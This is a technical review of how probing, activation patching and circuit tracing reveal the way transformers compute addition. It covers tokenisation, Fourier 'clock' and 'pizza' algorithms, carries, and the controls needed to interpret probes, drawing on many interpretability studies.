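# Comparing activation patching, probing and circuit tracing on arithmetic

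## What the three methods ask of a network

Probing, activation patching and circuit tracing are methods for finding out how a neural network computes its output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a network as well as its answers. Researchers have applied all three to arithmetic, especially addition, in both large language models and small networks trained only on sums. Nearly all of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's AI assistants, and the methods are hard to understand without some idea of how a transformer processes a sum.

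### A sum on its way through a transformer

A model receives the prompt "23+45=" as a series of tokens, the pieces of text in its vocabulary, perhaps "23", "+", "45" and "=". Models split text differently. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) kept most of their numbers to 300 or below because the model they mainly studied, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, splits larger integers into several tokens. LLaMA, another of their models, has a separate token for every digit, so it produces the answer 68 in two steps.

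The model turns each token into a vector, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at "=" assigns a weight to each token so far, reads from the tokens' streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at "=". The MLP block works within a single position. Each of its hidden units, called MLP neurons, computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "=" by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.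 If the model adds correctly, "68" has the highest probability.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write all this as one long addition. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ),

and because the final multiplication is linear, the logit of "68" is a sum too, with a term for every attention head, a term for every MLP block and one for the original token. A researcher can therefore single out one component's contribution, or swap it for another, without taking the rest of the network apart.

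In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at "23" never contains anything about 45. The addition must therefore happen at "45" or at "=", after attention has brought the two numbers together.

### Three methods and their questions

Researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations (the values the network computes on a given input). The probe shows whether that quantity can be read at a given place in the network. For example, a researcher might collect the residual stream at "=" for thousands of sums and train a probe to predict the units digit of the total. For "23+45=", a good probe returns 8.

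Activation patching tests what a network's output depends on. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another prompt and measures how the output changes. For example, one could copy the output of a single MLP block from a run on "23+46=" into a run on "23+45=" and see whether the score for "69" increases relative to the score for "68". Researchers often measure this change with the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of the other.

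Circuit tracing is the newest of the three methods. In the version described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the researcher replaces the MLP blocks with sparse learned features and draws a graph of how those features influence each other and the answer on one prompt. The graph shows which features led to the answer. Researchers make this replacement because a single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, whereas a learned feature is active on few inputs and more often has a meaning people can describe. In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, some features track last digits and others track the approximate size of the total.

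Circuit tracing's name makes it easy to confuse with circuit search, an older practice that grew out of patching. In circuit search, researchers patch or ablate (remove) a network's own heads, blocks or connections to find a small set that suffices for a task. Circuit tracing instead yields features of a substitute for the network.

### Correlational and causal evidence

Probing provides correlational evidence that an activation varies with some quantity across many inputs, while the network runs undisturbed. Researchers get causal evidence by changing an activation and observing what follows. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses this distinction to divide the field's methods into observation and intervention.

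A linear probe can find a sum that the network has not computed, because the probe can do the addition itself. Suppose that attention has copied both numbers to "=" but the network has not yet added them. If a linear probe with weights w₁ reads 23 there and another with weights w₂ reads 45, then a probe with weights w₁ + w₂ reads 68, and it will also give the right total for every other pair of numbers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between a property that an activation encodes and one that a probe can merely compute from it. They raise this as a concern about complex, nonlinear probes, but for sums a linear probe is enough to cause the problem. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

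Probing and patching can give different results on the same network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both methods to a 12-layer vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes in synthetic images until it made no errors. The network predicts the count from one special token that gathers information from the whole image. By the middle layers, a linear probe could decode the count from that token with about 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang patched the token at that depth from an image with two shapes into the run on an image with one, the prediction stayed at one. Patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers. The tokens covering the shapes showed the reverse pattern. Patching them in the middle layers shifted the prediction, even though probes decoded the count from them poorly there. In the final layers, probes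 decoded it well but patching had no effect.

Both halves of this result are ambiguous. When a linear probe fails, the count may still be present in some nonlinear form, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing. A transplant can also fail to have an effect even if the count matters. Huang and Chang suspect that attention was still writing the count into the special token after the middle layers, which would drown out whatever the transplant had put there. The experiment does establish that a probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to what patching that layer will do.

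*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Ablating features that both a probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that fit formulas to data. It reverses the usual order by applying probes to components that interventions have already shown to matter, which tests the probing itself.

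Causal evidence also has gaps. A patch can show that the answer depends on what is at a certain place in the network without showing what is there or how the network computed it. Barez and colleagues add that a network may store the same information in several places, in which case a component with a strong effect can be a small part of the mechanism. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), researchers cannot in general reuse an effect they measured at one site when they describe the rest of the circuit.

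A traced graph is harder to place on either side. Its edges are causal claims about the substitute network, which copies the original imperfectly. For an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Until a graph is tested on the original model, it is causal evidence only about the substitute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by suppressing features in the original model.

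### Why researchers use sums

Sums have exact answers, and sums of small numbers are few enough to test them all. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activate each feature. When they had labelled features from examples of ordinary text, they mislabelled a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" as "the total ends in 5". The plots guard against this mistake because they include sums like 7+8, which would activate only a feature for the total.

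Inputs are just as easy to control. Changing 45 to 46 raises one operand and the total by one and leaves the rest of the prompt the same. Researchers can also change both numbers and keep the total, since 31+37 is also 68. Stolfo and colleagues used such pairs to separate the places that carry the operands from the places that carry the result. When the two prompts had different totals, the MLP blocks in the later half of GPT-J, at the final token, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the totals were the same, they accounted for 4.4%. So these blocks matter mostly for the result, and hardly any other subject would have allowed such a direct test.

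Arithmetic also has familiar intermediate steps. Adding 27 and 45 on paper involves a units digit (2) and a carry (1), and estimating the answer gives a rough size (about 70), so researchers know in advance which quantities to look for in the network. A short argument by Ameisen and colleagues shows that some intermediate step must exist. A neuron or feature that reads the two operands directly receives one contribution from each, f(a) and g(b), and is active when f(a) + g(b) is high enough. Suppose it is active for 23+45 and for 22+46, which both make 68. The same four contributions appear in 23+46 and 22+45, so the unit must be active for at least one of those as well, even though they make 69 and 67. No single unit can therefore detect a total of exactly 68 directly from the operands.

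Researchers can also build a network to suit their question. The small transformer in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) learned six-digit addition, including cases such as 77778+22222, where a carry in the last column causes carries in all the others. Circuits are easier to isolate in a network trained only on addition.

Arithmetic is attractive for comparing methods mainly because there are rival accounts of how language models add, and they predict different internals. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that the model represents numbers on a helix and combines the helices of the two operands into a helix for the sum. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that the model anticipates carries by looking only one digit ahead. Ameisen and colleagues describe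 many partial rules working in parallel. A method is informative to the extent that its results would differ under these accounts. This also depends on the sums tested. For example, "23+45=" involves no carry, so it can't help distinguish a good account of carrying from a bad one.

### What sums leave out

All three methods are easier to apply to arithmetic than to most subjects, so a method that works on sums may not work on open-ended text. Probing needs labels, and we can calculate the carry in any sum but not how polite a sentence is. Activation patching needs matched pairs of prompts, which are easy to make for sums. The advantage is less obvious for circuit tracing, which takes the network's attention patterns as given and traces only what passes along them. Leaving out how those patterns form may matter little in a short sum. But finding the right option in a multiple-choice question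 depends largely on where the model attends, and Ameisen and colleagues show that their graph for such a question misses how the model chose. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Results on other prompts suggest that findings about sums may not generalize. In GPT-J, late MLP blocks accounted for 40.2% of the effect on sums but only 4.2% when Stolfo and colleagues had the model recall facts. The largest effects in fact recall were in early layers, at the subject of the question. Lindsey and colleagues traced many kinds of prompt and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts.

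Still, a model can use the same addition features outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found their feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They had first identified the feature on plain sums, and might well have struggled to interpret it from citations alone.

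### Results of different kinds

Suppose three researchers study "23+45=" in the same model. One trains a probe that reads the units digit 8 from the residual stream at "=" with 98% accuracy. Another patches the MLP block of layer 20 and shifts the logits most of the way from 68 to 69. A third draws a graph in which a feature for "one number ends in 3 and the other in 5" feeds a feature for "the total ends in 8". The first researcher has found a decodable variable, the second has found a location, and the third has produced a graph. These results neither contradict nor confirm one another, and they can't be ranked because probe accuracy, logit shifts and the legibility of a graph have no common scale.

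The three methods also cover different inputs. A probe's accuracy is an average over many sums, a patch compares two sums, and a circuit-tracing graph describes the computation for one. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between circuits for a whole task, which researchers find by averaging over a dataset, and circuits for a single query. Researchers do combine methods. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe finding a circuit by patching and then checking it with probes. Such a check is useful only to the extent that both methods can be used to answer the same question.

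The obvious remedy is to use all three methods to answer the same question, such as what the model would output if the units digit at "=" were 9 instead of 8. The probe's direction, the patched block and the traced feature then each imply a prediction about the same network that an intervention can prove wrong.

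## Choosing the sums, the model and the reference answer

Before applying all three methods to the same question, the researcher has to choose the sums, the network and the candidate algorithms to distinguish between. Each choice limits what the researcher can find with any of the methods.

### The sums

The choice of operand range depends largely on how the model tokenizes numbers. The largest number that fits in one token is 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama 3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied all three models, so they kept both operands between 0 and 99. With this range, every answer is a single token, and the model must compute the whole sum by the "=" position. However, the range excludes long chains of carries, as in 77778+22222.

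The way a model writes numbers affects what it has to compute at "=". Given "347+231=", Llama 3 8B has to produce 578 as a single token, but Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so it only has to produce the 5. For that it needs 3+2 and whether the tens carry. It can compute the other digits in later steps, so it may never represent the whole sum at once. If a probe failed to find 578 at "=" in Gemma, the cause might be the choice of model rather than a weakness of probing.

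Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for this difference inside the networks. They ranked MLP neurons by how well their activations distinguish the subproblems in one column, such as 7+1 in the units, to get a group of neurons for each digit position. Then they patched one group at a time. For example, moving the units group's activations from a run on 261+512 (773) into a run on 347+231 (578) should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such patches produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition pairs for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. So a model that reads and writes whole numbers as single tokens still works partly digit by digit. In Gemma, the hundreds group took up 70–90% of the MLP neurons per layer, the tens group shrank drastically after a few layers, and there was no units group. One would expect this of a model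 that only has to write the first digit and check for a possible carry.

This evidence has limits. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups, so the circuits are not small. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the success rates were only 15–34%. Gemma also differs from the Llama models in more than tokenisation, so a comparison with this one model can't establish that tokenisation is the cause.

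The main prompts in the same experiments contained no carries, so they could not show where the model handles them. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231. If the group contained the carry, the answer would have changed from 578 to 582. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 582. Something outside the units group probably handles carries.

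Changing the operation can change both the neurons involved and the mathematics needed to recognise what they do. In Llama 3 8B, addition and subtraction shared fewer than 20% of the 100 top-ranked neurons for each digit position. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 (it returns the remainder after dividing the product by 113). Standard Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, works for addition, but it suggested that these multiplication networks use nearly every period, which made them look uninterpretable. Each nonzero remainder modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. When analysed in terms of those exponents, the network uses only a few periods.

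Results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, used only prompts of the form "Calculate: 347+231 =" to find directions along which editing Llama 3 8B's activations changes a single digit of the answer. The edits carried over well to two rewordings of the prompt but markedly worse to a third. The format can also give the model a place for an intermediate step. The small multiplication transformer in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) writes a space before each digit of its answer and encodes the incoming carry at that space.

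Finally, researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong, since a patch can hardly restore a right answer the model never gave. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out nearly a fifth of the 10,000 sums for GPT-J, which was 80.5% accurate. The errors are still useful, though. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-J was given sums after four worked examples, 93% of its errors were off by a multiple of 10, so the units digit was right. An account of how GPT-J adds should explain that pattern, so it makes sense to run the methods on the prompts it gets right and keep the errors for a separate test.

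### Small networks, pretrained models and planted algorithms

The correct total is always known, but a reference answer for the algorithm the network actually uses is harder to obtain.

Small transformers trained on one task come closest to providing a reference answer, because they have few parts and researchers can write down formulas for their weights. But they are unrealistic, since they have only been trained to add. A pretrained language model has learned addition along with everything else. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for counting months. But nobody knows for certain how such a model adds, so when two methods disagree about it, researchers can't determine which is right.

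Even for small networks, the reference answer comes from interpretability research, often from interventions much like the ones being compared. A third option avoids this circularity by building a network to carry out a chosen algorithm and scoring each method against that algorithm. But the chosen algorithm may be tidier than anything a network would learn, so a method that recovers it may still fail on a trained network.

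### Four ways to add 18 and 4

There are four main candidates for how a network might add.

If the network uses column addition, it computes 8+4=12, keeps the 2 and carries 1 into the tens. Its activations should then represent the carry separately from the digits. Switching off the carry should change the answer from 22 to 12, leaving the units digit unchanged.

A network could also store answers, retrieving 22 for the pair (18, 4) as it might retrieve the capital of a country. It could then answer without computing intermediate quantities, but it should fail on pairs missing from its training data. Zhou and colleagues add that the answer should appear abruptly, at the layers that retrieve it. They tested this on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they had fine-tuned on sums, by converting the residual stream into a prediction after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was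 seldom exact but often within 10 of the answer, which counts against simple retrieval.

The third candidate is a large collection of partial rules. One neuron might promote totals in the twenties, another even totals, and another totals that leave 2 when divided by 5. Only 22 satisfies all three. Researchers have found neurons with such rules in pretrained models. If this candidate is right, removing one neuron should do limited damage, and only to the sums its rule covers.

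The fourth candidate, addition by rotation, places numbers on circles and adds their angles. It is hard to distinguish from partial rules because a circle with period 5 also favours totals that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. However, rotation requires an angle for each operand and a step that combines the two angles, which a collection of rules does not.

### Rotation worked through

On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. With T=10, 18 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the units digit of 22, and the network computes it without a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark identified four main periods in GPT-J's representation of numbers, and the same calculation works for each of them.

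| Period T | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the total | Totals from 0 to 198 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 4, … (100 totals) |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, … (40 totals) |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, … (20 totals) |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 and 122 |

In principle, the period of 100 makes the other three redundant, since the remainder modulo 100 determines theirs. It narrows the possibilities to 22 and 122, which the circles can't separate because all four repeat every 100. The representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose also has a linear part, which grows with the number and can distinguish the two.

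But a network's activations are imprecise, so the shorter periods help. Suppose the network scores each candidate total c by adding up cos(2π(22−c)/T) over the periods it uses. With T=100 alone, 22 scores 1 and its neighbours 21 and 23 score 0.998, so a little noise would change the answer. With only T=2, 5 and 10, 22 scores 3, but so do 2, 12 and 32. With all four periods, 22 scores 4, its neighbours score 1.12, and the next-highest score below 100 is 3.81, for 12 and 32.

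To single out 22, the network needs the long period for the tens digit and something shorter for the units digit. The shorter part can be T=10, or T=2 and T=5 together, because an even number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 2. If this account is right, losing the long period should cause errors of 10 or more but leave the units digit correct, while losing the short periods should cause small errors.

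### The clock and the pizza

The idea that networks add by rotation comes from research on modular addition, where totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. They found that it represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for five key frequencies w, all multiples of 2π/113. The attention and MLP layers then combine the operands with the identity

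cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The logit of each candidate c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies. Every term peaks at the correct c, and elsewhere the waves tend to cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

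Earlier in training, the same network had memorised the answers to its training sums. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through the data, it was right on those sums and wrong on most others. The rotation mechanism formed gradually, but accuracy on new sums rose late and suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. A researcher who checked only the training sums could not have told whether the network was using memorised answers or rotation.

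Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can differ in this way even when they are perfect on new sums. They named the algorithm above the clock and described a rival, the pizza. Both put numbers on circles. In the pizza algorithm, though, the network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

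The direction of this point depends on half the total, and the MLP block doubles the angle. The resulting logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the operands. This factor is a weakness because it is zero when the operands are opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their totals are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, which added modulo 59, was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

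The extra factor also makes it possible to test which of the two algorithms a network uses. In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network had constant attention, meaning it weighted both operands equally whatever they were. A network with ordinary attention behaved like the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the trained networks switched from one type to the other. Many fitted neither type, and only about a third of the one-layer networks had clearly circular representations.

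Others dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two published networks and trained hundreds more. In both types of network, the inputs to MLP neurons sharing a frequency formed the flat disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both types as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number.

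Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe an algorithm, so clock and pizza are a less secure example than they first seemed. The general lesson still holds, because memorising and rotating gave equal accuracy on the training sums. Networks that share an algorithm can also differ in ways that matter to a comparison. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and found the same Fourier-based algorithm in all that generalised. But by changing how the training signal was spread over neurons, they raised the effective number of neurons in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while accuracy on new sums stayed at 98%. If one team probes a network of the first kind and another searches one of the second kind for a circuit, they may report very different mechanisms without either being wrong. A comparison should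 therefore run all three methods on the same trained weights.

### Fourier features in language models

Zhou and colleagues showed that GPT-2-XL, after fine-tuning on addition with operands up to 260, uses circles to add even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. The fine-tuned model reached 99.7% accuracy. For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation. Others raised the logits of every number with the right remainder, such as all even numbers, which they call classification. The strongest short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and for this example the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

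They then removed either the long or the short periods from the outputs of the model's layers. Removing long periods from the MLP blocks lowered accuracy to 36%, with errors of 10, 50 and 100. Removing short periods from attention lowered it to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. Both kinds of failure match the worked example's predictions. Attention and the MLP blocks do not divide the work strictly, since removing short periods from both lowered accuracy to 27%.

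The removals matter because a Fourier peak by itself is weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe predicted the last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's number embeddings (the vectors it assigns to number tokens).

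Whether a model represents numbers as circles, using Fourier features, seems to depend on its training. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no sign of Fourier features and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model.

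Fu and colleagues offer an explanation based on tokenisation. If every operand and total is a single token, the task involves no remainders. If a long number is split into three-digit tokens, the model must compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. They trained transformers from scratch on both kinds of addition. With operands of up to nine digits, linear probes read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings almost perfectly. With single-token numbers, the probes stayed near chance, and the representations varied with the optimiser and the random seed. The two tasks also differ in the number of distinct sums, so tokenisation may not be the only cause. The number base also had an effect, since networks trained on sums in base 15 developed remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead.

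## Reading numbers out of activations with probes

Probing is the easiest way to look for the quantities the candidate algorithms require, such as carries and angles, because the researcher only has to run the network on many sums, save the activations and fit a small model to them.

### Fitting a probe

Researchers first choose where in the network to look. For sums, they often read the residual stream at "=", just before the answer, and fit a separate probe at every layer. They can also probe at other tokens. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave language models short chains of equations such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and fitted a probe for every combination of layer, token and variable. Before the models began writing out their working, no probe could reliably read a value that required a calculation. The values needed for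 the answer became readable while the models were writing.

Researchers must also choose which quantity the probe predicts and in what form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) probed Gemma 2 2B for the first digit of its answers to three-digit sums. A linear probe that outputs one number, which they rounded to a digit, did poorly at every layer. A logistic probe, which has separate weights for each of the ten digits, reached about 92% in the last layers. So did a circular probe, which projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. The digits seem to lie around a circle, so a linear probe can't put them in order along a single axis.

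The researcher then fits the probe. For a numerical target f, ridge regression finds the weights w and constant k that minimise

Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + k − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hⱼ is the activation on sum j. The second term penalises large weights, and setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. For a target with separate classes, such as a digit, logistic regression computes a score w_c·h + k_c for each class c, converts the scores into probabilities, and minimises

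−Σⱼ log p(correct class of sum j) + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖².

The operand pairs in the test set should not appear in the training set. If "23+45=" is in one set and "Calculate 23+45" is in the other, the probe can remember 68. Kudo and colleagues therefore allowed no arithmetic expression to appear in both sets. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put prompts with the same number pair in the same set for most of its number probes. It makes sense to treat 45+23 as the same pair too. Even then, each number can appear in both sets, so the probe may learn a separate contribution for every number.

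Finally, the researcher reports accuracy on the test set at each layer, or R² for a numerical target. R² is the share of the target's variation that the probe explains, so always predicting the average scores 0. Accuracy also needs a baseline. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probed two training stages of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3 on sums with up to six digits. At the end of the prompt, the probes identified incoming carries with 71% and 74% accuracy, averaged over layers, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 57%. For the digits of the result, the probes reached 23%, which is below the 25% that always guessing the most common digit would have scored, though well above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random.

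### What a linear probe can work out for itself

A linear probe can add two operands, a and b, that the network has copied to the "=" position but not added. More generally, if the activation is the sum of a vector that depends only on a and a vector that depends only on b, any linear readout has the form f(a) + g(b). How much we can learn from a successful probe therefore depends on how closely a function of this form can match the target.

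The formula f(a) + g(b) fails completely for the angle of the total. The clock algorithm builds cos(2π(a+b)/T) from products of the operands' sines and cosines, which a linear probe can't form. When both operands run from 0 to 99 and T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, the cosine averages to zero over all b for any fixed a, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict it. The same is true of b, and even the best choice of f and g gives an R² of 0. With T=2, for example, the cosine gives the parity of the total, and the total is odd exactly when one operand is odd and the other is even.

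Probe results for carries are harder to interpret. The units column carries when its two digits add up to 10 or more, which is a nonlinear threshold. A regression probe that predicts the carry as 0 or 1 can reach an R² of at most 0.67 from copied operands. But a logistic probe applies its own threshold, so if it can read both units digits, it can identify every carry by adding them and comparing the sum with 9.5. High accuracy from a carry classifier therefore doesn't by itself show that the model computed the carry.

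The units digit of the total is also only partly readable. A ten-way logistic probe can estimate the sum of the two units digits and assign a different answer to each value from 5 to 14, which covers 75 of the 100 possible pairs. It can't get all 100 right, because 0+0 and 5+5 end in 0 while 0+5 and 5+0 end in 5, and no score of the form f(a) + g(b) can favour 0 for the first two pairs and 5 for the other two.

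| Target | Best result from copied operands alone |
|---|---|
| Total, by regression | R² of 1 |
| cos(2π(a+b)/10), by regression | R² of 0 |
| Carry from the units, by regression | R² of 0.67 |
| Carry from the units, by logistic classifier | 100% accuracy |
| Units digit of the total, by logistic classifier | At least 75% accuracy, but not 100% |

Decoding the cosine shows that the network combined the operands nonlinearly somewhere before the probe, but not that it learned to do so. An untrained network also has nonlinear layers, and its random weights mix the operands in thousands of ways. A linear probe can sometimes combine these mixtures into an approximate product or threshold.

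### Controls

One control is to fit the same regression to the raw inputs instead of the activations, which shows how much of the probe's success comes from a simple correlation between the inputs and the target. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this for a small transformer trained to find a digit of a number written in another base. The regression predicted an intermediate quotient with an R² of 0.50 from the raw inputs and 0.96 from the activations.

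But a raw-input regression can't rule out that random nonlinear features help the probe, so Darade and Thorat also probed the network before training. They could already decode the intermediate quantities substantially, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Results from this control vary by task. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that follow links through a permutation, and its probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance.

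Training a probe on random labels tests whether it is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random part of speech, the same everywhere the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can only solve this control task by memorising. They call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

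For sums, a researcher could build a control task by giving each possible first operand a random digit as its label. Random labels for whole pairs would be useless, because no probe could predict them for new pairs. Even a good control task won't detect a probe that does the addition itself, since adding doesn't require memorisation. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), a control task that rewards pure memorisation may also be very different from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

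Limiting the probe's capacity makes memorisation harder. Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues' circular probe has only two weight vectors, yet it matched a probe with 512 hidden units.

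Comparing results at different tokens is another way to check whether a probe only exploits a skewed set of labels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), a probe could read a difference between numbers at one token but had a negative R² for the same quantity at a later token. If the probe had only exploited skewed labels, it should have worked about equally well at both.

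The most direct way to test whether a probe is doing the addition itself is to compare the layers at which the operands and the answer become readable. Sun and colleagues could read the operands' digits at layer 5 of Gemma with 88–100% accuracy, but could read the correct answer's first digit well only in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as they could read the operands. This is good evidence that they weren't adding, but it isn't conclusive, because each probe had only 560 training sums, which may be too few to learn addition from the way early layers represent digits.

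### Carries and off-by-one errors

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used probes to explain why language models often get a digit wrong by exactly one. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes one digit per token. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every activation they studied followed only correct digits.

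Each digit of the answer depends on the raw sum of its column and the carry coming in from the right. The carry potential is the value of that carry before rounding down. In 123+392+136, the hundreds column has a raw sum of 5, and the columns to its right have raw sums of 14 and 11. The potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

They fitted logistic probes to most of these quantities and a regression probe to the potential, all at the final layer and for the fifth digit of the answer.

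| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

Some of these scores are more informative than others. Reading the model's digit from the final layer is nearly trivial, because the model is about to write it. The model also gets about 86% of digits right, so a probe for the correct digit could score well by reading the one the model writes. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a set of sums, half of which the model got wrong, and their probes still found the correct first digit more than 90% of the time.

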